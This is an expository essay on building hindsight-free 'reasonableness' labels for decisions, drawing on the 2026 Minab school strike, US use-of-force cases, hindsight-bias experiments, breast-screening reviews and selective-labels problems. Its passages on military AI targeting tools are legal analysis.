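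Checking the target at Minab seems to have required little effort. The building could not move, and Boothby notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that a long military build-up had given planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets with care. But officials told Bloomberg that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that software had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Even so, if looking at recent imagery takes 20 minutes per target, a thousand targets would take about 333 hours, which ten analysts could finish in a little over four working days. If planners didn't have that time, it was because somebody had chosen a schedule that didn't allow for it.

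The rule's standard is what was feasible, not what officers usually do, and a check is still feasible if people habitually skip it. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of fundamental targeting doctrine, but also that relying on outdated imagery was common. If labellers treated the typical officer as the reasonable officer, they would have to excuse that failure because it was common. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast, AI-supported campaigns will lower the standard in this way, as people come to judge what is reasonable by the new pace.

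The opposite mistake is to choose the checks by working backwards from the disaster. Once the school has been destroyed, anyone can name a search that would have found it, and with enough ingenuity they can do the same for almost any error. People who do not know how the cases turned out should therefore write the list of checks for a type of case, such as fixed buildings with old database entries.

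### A narrow reading and a duty to verify

The Pentagon's law of war manual supports the narrow reading. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) quotes its requirement that people using force discriminate in good faith "based on the information available to them at the time". If "available" means what was in front of them, the officers made a reasonable error. Kumar contrasts this with the view of Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands that the law requires accurate intelligence before an attack, including the location of protected objects. On that reading, the officers cannot rely on a file they had a duty to improve.

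Other lawyers reach a similar result by treating the duty to verify as a separate rule. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that a good-faith mistake about the building breached the rule of distinction but thinks the attack almost certainly breached the duty of precaution. Just Security's analysis is stricter about distinction. It accepts that the United States allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, but holds that a negligent belief, even a sincere one, does not make a strike lawful. It also treats failure to verify as a separate violation.

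Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, says that attackers must gather as much relevant information as possible before a strike, and that anyone judging them later must use only the information available at the time. The ban on hindsight therefore does not excuse officers who failed to find out what they could beforehand.

The duty to verify also affects the dispute about whether a reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction. On the narrow reading, Minab resembles the truck full of irrigation pipes, and lawyers will disagree about whether there was a breach. If information from a feasible check counts, the conclusion was both false and unreasonable, so there was a breach on either view.

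It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime, and a reasonableness label cannot settle that. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the failure to update the records and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which made the strike a war crime. Rona argued later that month, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Just Security's earlier analysis found no sign of the intent that the Rome Statute requires. Marta Bo, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), replies in effect that a gross failure to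 verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness.

The Pentagon has not published its own account. Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, KEYT reports, but an official said the command then needed to investigate further because the failures went back years. In September, after the UN report, the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing and it had nothing to announce, according to The Times of Israel. The second row of the table therefore still relies on what unnamed officials have told reporters. The evidence for the third row is much stronger because anyone can look at the archived images.

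### When the information starts and stops

In Graham v. Connor (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not "with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car in which Graham was a passenger. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored explanations about his diabetes, and he ended up with a broken foot and other injuries. Connor then learned that nothing had happened at the shop. Under the Court's rule, a judgment of the force can take into account what Graham and his friend said about his condition, because the officers heard it before they used force, but not the report from the shop, which came afterwards.

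Graham settled the latest point from which a court may use information, but some courts still disagreed about how far back they could look. In 2016 Roberto Felix, a traffic officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls linked to the car Barnes was driving. Felix ordered Barnes out, and Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition on. The car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, about two seconds later, fired the first of two shots into the car. Barnes died at the scene.

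In Barnes v. Felix, the lower courts applied a "moment of threat" rule, which considers only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led to the shooting. Officer Felix was clinging to a moving car, which plainly put him in danger, so he won. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, holding that courts must consider all the circumstances, including the events that led up to the shot.

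The choice of starting point can reverse the label. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the appeal court's decision, which favoured Felix as the moment-of-threat rule required. In a separate opinion, he wrote that the force had been excessive given all the circumstances, including Felix's decisions to draw a gun and jump onto the car.

Considering a longer period can also help an officer. A driver who reaches under the seat looks much more dangerous if, ten minutes earlier, they threatened to fetch a gun. The Supreme Court did not decide that Felix had acted unreasonably. It sent the case back and left open how far an officer's own role in creating a danger should count against the officer. A dataset builder who cuts body-camera footage to the last two seconds, perhaps only to save storage, has adopted the moment-of-threat rule.

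At Minab, the end of the period matters too. Three missiles hit the compound according to Just Security, or two according to other reports. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and began calling parents, and the second missile hit that room. If anybody could still have stopped or diverted a later missile, that missile needs its own entry with a later cut-off, because the first strike may have produced new information. If nobody could intervene after launch, the cut-off is the launch. Boothby similarly asks whether the weapon had a camera and an operator who could have turned it away.

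### A person, an organisation or a machine

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them, officials told reporters, but in a system with no connection to the main target database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The government therefore had the information even if the officers did not, so a label about the organisation may use the analyst's note. A label about an officer may use it only if a reasonable search would have found it.

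Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the analysts' warnings suggest commanders should have known of the risk. That seems right for judging a state, since otherwise an army could protect itself by storing such warnings where no targeting officer would look. The same standard would be harsh on a junior officer who had no access to the system that held them.

When software is involved, the reference decision-maker can be a person with ordinary human evidence, a person aided by the system, or the system with its own sensors. Suppose the drone above the farmer's truck had carried a sensor whose processed readings showed that the tubes were thin-walled and empty. An officer with only the video could still reasonably have concluded that the truck was military, but not one whose screen displayed the sensor result. If the system recorded the reading but never displayed it, the label is "yes" for the officer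 and "no" for the system. Conversely, if an interpreter had heard that morning that the village was expecting irrigation pipes, the officer would have had a reason for doubt that the system lacked.

The choice should follow the purpose. To judge the officer, the label should assume a person with the equipment the officer had. To judge how well the system used its sensors, it should assume only the system's inputs. (Labels based on evidence that the classifier never receives also affect what it learns.)

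When a system aided the person, the file has to include how far that system deserved to be trusted. The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to prepare targets for the Iran campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Whatever part Maven played in the error, an officer who took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the target had no evidence of such a check. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence. The absence of a warning may be stronger evidence in the newer version, so the label needs to record which version the officer had.

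Natali Gbele concludes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders have a legal duty to assess the AI system's reliability as well as the target. Bo adds that these platforms let planners choose datasets and flag old data. Bo argues that if planners fed such a system outdated data, the failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty of precaution.

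Wolf applies the duty to verify at every stage: deciding which groups an army may lawfully attack, choosing a method and the features that identify members, and classifying and locating each person. Wolf's example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, although the report's accuracy is disputed. Lavender is said to have rated most residents from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as members of armed groups. An operator then reportedly checked only that the person was male. If the file contains only the rating and the person's sex, an assessor may have little basis for answering anything but "yes". On Wolf's view, the file should also cover how the developers chose the features and how often those features pick out civilians.

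### Fixed parameters or contextual judgement

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI will force armies to make the law of targeting more exact. Words such as "doubt" and "feasible" leave commanders considerable freedom, but software needs parameters. An army might decide, for example, that there is no doubt once it is 80% certain that an object is military. Vestner allows different thresholds for different situations, but none below 50%, because uncertainty would then exceed certainty. Vestner expects statistical certainty to replace the reasonable commander's judgement, even in decisions made without AI, because a single set of definitions is simpler for an army to use.

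Vestner also suggests that an army may treat a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts sharply with military constraints. A fixed threshold like this can exclude precautions that would save many lives. Suppose a list of 1,000 target buildings includes one school with 150 people inside, and checking recent imagery would always reveal it. For any one building, the check has a 0.1% chance of preventing harm, far below the threshold, but it saves an expected 0.15 lives per building, or 150 lives over the whole list.

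*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) defends contextual human judgement against this trend. Dorsey worries that decision-support systems will reduce the weighing of civilian harm to a computation and crowd out ethical and legal reasoning, so that commanders make decisions they can justify by an algorithm's output but not by law. One example is the casualty cut-off value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths that armies have used in approving strikes. Wolf's reading of "feasible" also makes it hard to fix a number in advance, though Wolf does not object to numbers as such. Longer reviews mean fewer targets, and stricter accuracy requirements mean more fighters escape, so the right amount of checking depends on the stakes in each case.

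Vestner's argument is strongest for rules that programmers write by hand. A classifier that learns from labels can pick up a threshold for doubt from the labellers' verdicts, so nobody has to write one down. The judgement is still not contextual, however, because the classifier applies that threshold, which is harder to find and dispute than a written 80%. A system trained to give probabilities can leave the threshold to the commander, which addresses part of Dorsey's concern.

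A sensible compromise is to decide in advance what goes in the file and leave the conclusion to the assessor. A rule that imagery must be less than twelve months old is arbitrary for images close to the cutoff, but it only limits what the assessor sees, and the assessor still decides how much doubt is too much.

### A specification for annotators

These instructions are for labels that judge people who decide with the help of software. For labels that judge only the software, a list of its inputs replaces the fourth instruction.

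1. Write down the decision, the post of the person who made it, and the category in question. Open a new entry for each later decision that somebody could still have changed.
2. Stop at the last moment when the decision-maker could have acted differently. Leave out everything that people learned afterwards, including the outcome.
3. Start when the decision-maker first became involved in the case. Add any earlier events that the decision-maker knew about.
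4. Imagine a competent person in that post with the equipment the post had. Include what the software displayed, which version it was, and what the organisation knew about its errors. Leave out sensor readings that nobody could have seen in time.
5. Include records held elsewhere in the organisation if that person could have obtained them in time. List the others separately, for anyone who wants to judge the organisation.
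6. Add what each check on the standing list for this type of case would have found, even if nobody made the check. For a fixed building, the checks are the date of the last database review, satellite imagery less than twelve months old, and a search of maps and the web for the site. If nobody can now reconstruct a result, write "unknown".
7. Leave out a check only if there was no time for it or its cost or danger was out of proportion to the harm it might have prevented. For a planned decision, count the time from the start of planning, and do not shorten it because the organisation chose to decide many cases at once. In a sudden emergency, count only the seconds the person had.
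8. Answer "yes" or "no": could a reasonable person with this information have put the case in the category? Then answer again without the checks that nobody made, and keep both answers. For the Minab building and the category "military", the first answer is "no" and the second, if the press reports are right, is "yes".

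## Collecting labels of what was reasonable at the time

The instructions above tell annotators to ignore everything that people learned after the decision. Annotators who know how the case ended usually cannot do this even when they try, so a project that wants reasonableness labels or belief labels has to control what its annotators know.

### Why an instruction to ignore the outcome fails

Fischhoff (1975) ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so the sentence was false for three of them. On average, students told no ending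 gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. The estimate for the reported ending was higher in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some of that increase could be legitimate, because an outcome can teach a reader something about how such wars go. That justification does not apply to the next two experiments, which asked students to disregard the ending they had learned. In one, they had to answer as if they had not known it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who had not known it, which is close to asking an annotator what a reasonable officer would have thought, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8.

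Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Pinto (2024) also found no significant difference, but its summary is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues that the two may describe the same data. The size of the bias in short stories about strangers is therefore uncertain. Experiments that ask for a legal or professional verdict are closer to labelling, and most of them have found large effects.

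Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a drawbridge. In one version, a city was deciding whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter, when ice and debris might jam under it and cause a flood. In the other versions, the city had decided against it, the flood had come and a bakery was suing. All the students heard essentially the same six witnesses. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worthwhile if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%. Of the students asked before the flood, 6 of 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while 15 of 26 (58%) asked after it held the city liable for not having done so.

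The judge warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference. People are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a planning meeting, which may explain part of the gap between the first group and the others, but it cannot explain why the warning failed.

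Hindsight bias distorts the probability that people assign to an outcome. Knowing the outcome can also distort how they rate the decision, even when the probability is fixed. This effect is called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor chose an operation that kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the doctor's thinking on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

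The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something more, so a later experiment used a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although he could not have predicted where the wheel would stop.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated the successes higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found the bias, including among people who said outcomes should not matter. Stating the probability in the file is therefore not enough to protect a reasonableness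 label, because an annotator who accepts that the chance of death was 8% may still rate the decision lower if the patient died.

### Professionals do it too

The standard of care in medicine is a reasonableness test much like the reasonable-commander standard. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient was injured. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, judged whether the care met their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

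Every patient in that study was harmed, so it could not show how reviewers would judge the care without knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, in which 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners read cases with a bad outcome, a good outcome or no stated outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 44% of those who read about a bad outcome called the care adequate, against 84% with no outcome and 88% with a good one. In a chest-pain case that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor care, 5% called the care adequate with a bad outcome, 8% with no outcome and 24% with a good one, so the good outcome changed the ratings more than the bad one did. In a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Years of experience did not affect the ratings.

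Knowing the outcome also changes how likely professionals think a diagnosis was and how many errors they see in a doctor's reasoning. *The impact of hindsight bias on the diagnosis of perioperative events* (Millan, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) found that anaesthesia staff gave a diagnosis a higher probability if the case description opened by naming it as the right one. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder* (Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino, 2016), doctors reported twice as many reasoning errors in a case when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong. A dataset that marks flaws in an officer's reasoning would be open to the same bias.

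Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies that failed to reduce hindsight bias by urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or warning them about the bias. Making people write down reasons why the case could have ended differently helped somewhat but did not remove the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) still finds no discernible effect of warnings, and says only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

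*Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), however, asked people to rate an offender's risk of reoffending and found no significant hindsight bias in 49 forensic professionals. It also found that making 52 novices aware of the bias reduced it. But the professionals were spread over three conditions, with about 16 in each, which is too few to rule out a bias as large as the Dutch doctors showed. Hiding the outcome from labellers is often possible, so it would be unwise to build a labelling project on that result.

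### Cancers that appear between screenings

Radiologists have produced labels of this kind for decades. Breast-screening programmes invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually every two years. An interval cancer is one that doctors find after a woman has had a clear result and then develops symptoms before her next appointment. Radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram and classify the cancer as "missed" or as not visible at the time, often with a middle category for minimal signs. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that radiologists classify about 20–25% of interval cancers as missed.

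Calling a cancer "missed" is a judgment about what a competent reader should have done with the image. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes missed cancers as those with obvious findings that "in retrospect should have resulted in a recall". That phrase combines two standards, hindsight and what was reasonable at the time, and the results depend heavily on which one the review method favours.

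*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (Hofvind et al., 2005) tested this on 231 interval cancers from the Norwegian programme. Six radiologists with 9 to 34 years of experience first reviewed the images blinded, with the interval cancers mixed among 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases, and also did informed reviews. The radiologists scored what they saw from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the missed cancers in several ways.

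| How the reviewers worked, or how the researchers counted | Called missed, out of 231 |
|---|---|
| Blinded, each radiologist alone | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, in pairs | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, each radiologist alone | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, by consensus | 78 (33.8%) |
| At least four radiologists gave a score of 2 (probably benign) or more | 39 (16.8%) |
| The same count with a score of 4 (probably malignant) or more | 3 (1.3%) |

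The range from 1.3% to 35.9% reflects both hindsight and the choice of threshold. Informing the radiologists raised the share for individual reviewers from 19.9% to 35.9%. The drop from 16.8% to 1.3% came from a stricter threshold, which the researchers could try only because they had the scores.

A smaller Swedish study suggests that a tumour can influence reviewers even if they haven't seen it. McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, summarizes work by Moberg and colleagues on 59 interval cancers. When the researchers mixed these among 416 other screening films, three reviewing units found 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers. When the units received only the interval cancers, they found 27%, 27% and 25%. Knowing that every film came from a woman with cancer seems to have nearly doubled the rate.

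The mixed films also showed how often the reviewers' standards would lead to wrong recalls in daily work. The three units wrongly recalled 3%, 8% and 11% of the normal cases. At 11%, a reader might catch more of the hidden cancers but would also call back 1,100 of every 10,000 healthy women for further tests, and a programme may reasonably refuse to work that way. A review that includes only cancers cannot measure wrong recalls, so a reader who called every film suspicious would get a perfect score.

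Even in a mixed review, reviewers know they are taking part in a review. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, disguised old films as current ones and added them, no more than one at a time, to the daily work of three radiologists. Of 21 interval cancers, the study classified 3 (14%) as missed, compared with 6 (29%) in the usual mixed review. A difference of three cancers is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as in the larger studies.

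*Breast cancer missed at screening* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) compares the original readers' scores with the verdicts of a later, informed review. Most reviewers have no record of what the original readers thought, but in Norway two radiologists independently score each screening mammogram from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counts as positive. At least one original reader had given a positive score in 21% of the interval cancers that the reviewers classified as missed, compared with 8% of those they classified as true negatives.

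The later verdicts therefore had some connection to what was visible at the time. But for about four in five of the "missed" interval cancers, neither original reader had seen anything worth a score of 2. This does not prove that their conclusion was reasonable, since two trained people can both be careless, but anyone who says that no competent reader could have reached it would have to justify that claim. The original scores are the best records of belief in any of these studies, because the readers gave them before anyone could know the outcome. An organisation that expects to need labels later should start collecting such scores now.

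### A procedure for blinded labels

These steps assume a file that follows the specification in the previous section.

1. Freeze the record. Work from dated originals, and do not let anyone who knows the outcome summarize them. Fischhoff's students rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7 for relevance if they had read of a British victory, and at 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha one. A summarizer who knows the ending will tend to keep the details that fit it.

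2. Hide the outcome, whether it was good or bad. This prevents both hindsight bias and outcome bias. Remove later corrections and compensation letters, and check the file name, since a folder called "incidents" gives the answer away. Some cases, such as the school in Minab, are too well known to hide. Ask annotators afterwards whether they recognized the case, and store the answers of those who did separately.

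3. Mix in cases that ended well. Otherwise annotators can infer the outcome from having received the file at all. A batch of strikes should include many in which the target was what the officer thought it was. This is the expensive step: the Stockholm reviewers had to read about eight films for each interval cancer.

4. Ask for a probability before a verdict, and before mentioning any threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski's form did ask for the probability first, but the students already knew that 10% was the dividing line. Those who sided against the city gave averages of 16% before the flood and 18% after it, while those who sided with it gave about 7% in both cases. They may have chosen a side and then picked a number to match. An annotator who has not heard the threshold cannot do that.

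5. Use several annotators, and collect their answers before they talk to one another. This prevents one person's caution or boldness from becoming the label. It does not correct for hindsight, because Hofvind's informed radiologists called about as many cancers missed by consensus as they did alone.

6. Lock the answers, then reveal the outcome and ask again. Keep both sets. The difference between them gives a rough measure of how much the outcome influenced the panel, and the locked answers are the labels.

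Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about what the decision-maker knew, if the judge does not have all of that information. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats outcomes as possible evidence of how probable an event was or how good a decision was, and criticizes courts for having no consistent approach to them. If the tubes in the farmer's truck turn out to be pipes, an annotator may reasonably wonder whether somebody had warned the officer about a delivery. The right response is to look for the warning and, if it exists and the specification allows it, to add it to the file and give the new file to a fresh panel.

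A Norwegian trial of a newer kind of mammogram used a similar sequence. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first scored 110 earlier examinations blinded. None of the five saw anything suspicious in 53 of them, and the trial classified these as true negatives without discussion. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 using the later images and laboratory findings. This rule prevents an image that nobody found suspicious from being labeled a missed cancer in hindsight. Hindsight can still affect the verdicts on the other 57, so a reasonableness label should come from the blinded scores.

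### When the panel splits

High agreement among reviewers is poor evidence that their labels are free of hindsight bias. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed about whether care was reasonable more often than chance would explain. But they all knew that something had gone wrong, so they may have shared the resulting bias.

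The meaning of disagreement among annotators depends on the question they were asked. If the question is "Would you have concluded that the truck was military?" and four of seven careful officers say yes, the split supports a reasonableness label of "yes", because a reasonable person evidently could have concluded it. The same is true if only three say yes, but a majority vote would then produce a "no", which would reflect what the typical officer would have concluded. If the question is "Could a reasonable officer have concluded it?", a four-to-three split means that the annotators disagree about the standard of reasonableness.

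The probabilities from step 4 help to show why annotators disagree. Annotators who gave 0.5 and 0.9 read the evidence differently, and it may help to check whether one of them overlooked a page. Annotators who all gave 0.8 but reached different verdicts have different thresholds, or are imagining different commanders. More evidence about the truck will not settle that disagreement. The person who commissioned the labels may have to choose a threshold, or accept that the rule does not supply one.

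When annotators disagree, the dataset should record each annotator's probability and verdict. One reason is that a small panel's majority is unstable. If 60% of all qualified annotators would say yes on a case, a random panel of five has a majority for yes with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, where the terms are the chances of three, four and five yes votes. Two such panels would therefore reach opposite majorities 2 × 0.683 × 0.317 = 43% of the time. Recording only the majority would make the answer look clear, and a developer would later treat a classifier's disagreement with it as an error.

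Some users, such as courts and commanders, need a single answer because they must make a decision. They can apply a rule to the stored votes, such as "yes if at least two of five say yes", as long as they write down the rule.

### Language models as annotators

A project that needs eight readings for every useful label could try to reduce that work with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce answers in words. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel has explored the idea of a "silicon reasonable person", a model that predicts how ordinary people judge reasonableness. Such a model could be useful where the law refers to ordinary people's views. But a model that perfectly predicted the judgments of Kamin and Rachlinski's students who knew about the flood would also find the city liable 58% of the time, reproducing their hindsight bias.

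Anyone can test a model for hindsight bias by copying the design that Plaum and colleagues used with the Dutch doctors. The tester gives the model the same file with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome, in separate sessions, and compares the verdicts. If they differ, the model should be given only the version with no outcome. An instruction to disregard the outcome needs the same test before anyone relies on it, because such instructions work badly on people.

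Hiding the outcome from a model is harder than hiding it from a person, because the model may have memorized it from court judgments, accident reports or news stories in its training data. A model trained on reports about Minab may identify the building from the sports field and the blue and pink walls even if the file leaves out the name of the town. Changing names and dates helps, but distinctive facts can still identify a case, and removing them would change the evidence. Cases that became public only after the model's training data ends are safer, provided web search is switched off. For older cases, researchers can ask the model in a separate session what happened next. If its answers are correct much more often than those of people who have only the file, it has probably memorized the outcome, although wrong answers don't prove that it hasn't.

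Seven answers from one model are also likely to share the same mistakes, because they come from the same training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a panel of seven people, and shows little about whether reasonable people would agree. A model's answers belong in a separate field, next to a sample of blinded human labels large enough to show where the two differ.

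## Collecting labels of what turned out to be true

Nothing has to be hidden from the person writing a hindsight label, who should use everything that anyone has learned since the decision. Sometimes the label is easy to collect because somebody checked what happened, as when somebody looked at what the farmer's truck was carrying and found irrigation pipes. In other cases nobody checked, the answer is not known yet, the decision changed the outcome, or no investigation could settle the question. These problems are easy to miss because the database usually has a value in the outcome field anyway.

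### Missing outcomes

A judge finds out whether a defendant comes back to court only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention hides the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools try to predict. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Earlier human decisions determine which cases have an outcome on record, so those cases are not a random sample. The army unit's records have the same gap, because somebody may examine the trucks it bombs, but nobody learns what was in the trucks it let pass.

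*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. The cargo of the trucks that passed is a hidden label, because a roadblock could have revealed it. Loan repayment is a label of the second kind when an applicant never got a loan, because there is no repayment history.

A classifier trained only on cases with known outcomes can do worse than guessing on the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used emergency patients who had undergone catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and the label was whether doctors then opened or bypassed a blocked artery. Among tested patients the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on AUROC, the chance that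 a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked who suffered a major cardiac event within 30 days, and on that measure the models scored 0.381 to 0.478. A cardiac event is only a rough sign of missed disease, but random noise in the measure would pull the scores towards 0.5, not below it.

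An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have a heart disease that an ECG cannot show. Doctors also know the patients' symptoms and blood results, so they test 45 of those 50 but only 95 of the other 950. The disease is then present in 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) but only 5 of the 860 untested patients (0.6%). A classifier trained on the tested group learns that a normal ECG means a one-in-three risk, rather than 5%. If doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, that group has no such distortion, and the classifier can rate normal ECGs as more dangerous than abnormal ones. Models that Schubert and colleagues trained only on heart attacks that do show on an ECG performed much better, at 0.680 to 0.709.

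Comparing the share of cases with a known outcome under each decision can reveal the problem. If the shares differ widely, evaluators can look for another outcome that the records contain for everybody, and score the classifier separately on the cases nobody tested.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy uses differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose judges receive similar defendants, and the most lenient releases 90 in every 100 while a stricter one releases 70. From the lenient judge's 90, the analyst removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the classifier had detained them. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are on record, so the analyst can count how many failed to return to court and compare that with the count for the stricter judge's 70. The method cannot test a classifier that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

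Another remedy is to report the range of results that the missing outcomes allow. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a microlender as a graduate student. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and an AI system would approve 650, including 100 whom the officers refused. Of the 550 applicants approved by both, 30 defaulted. The system's default rate would be 30/650, or 4.6%, if all of those 100 would have repaid, and 130/650, or 20%, if none would have. Narrowing this range requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, chance decides which ones get an outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. The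 first assumption fails if a loan officer's decision depends on something in the interview that was not recorded.

An experiment gives firmer answers. If a lender randomly assigns applicants to officers with or without AI advice, both groups will contain about the same share of people who would default if given a loan. If the advised officers lend to 20 defaulters per 1,000 applicants and the others lend to 30, the advised officers must have refused about 10 more per 1,000, even though those refused applicants never had a loan to default on. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to compare two groups of human decision-makers exactly. For an AI system deciding alone, they still get only a range, though data from both groups can narrow it.

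Deliberately collecting some of the missing outcomes also helps. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks cases by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative to the resources needed to collect it. For example, an army can stop and search a few trucks to learn what they carry, though it cannot bomb trucks at random to find out.

### Late outcomes

Money laundering has no direct victim to report it, and few cases reach a court. Developers therefore train classifiers on suspicious activity reports, which banks and insurers send to the authorities when they suspect laundering. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), in *AMLGENTEX*, warn that these reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, note that banks generally get little feedback on their reports. They define a transaction's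 label as whether somebody should report it, rather than whether it was laundering.

In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained classifiers on claims made to Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, between January 2020 and December 2025. The dataset had 148 claims labelled "laundering", meaning that Fremtind had refused the claim and reported the customer. Another 1,582 were labelled as fraud, and 1,800 as suspected fraud without enough evidence for the police. About 2.5 million claims were labelled "legitimate" because nobody had investigated them.

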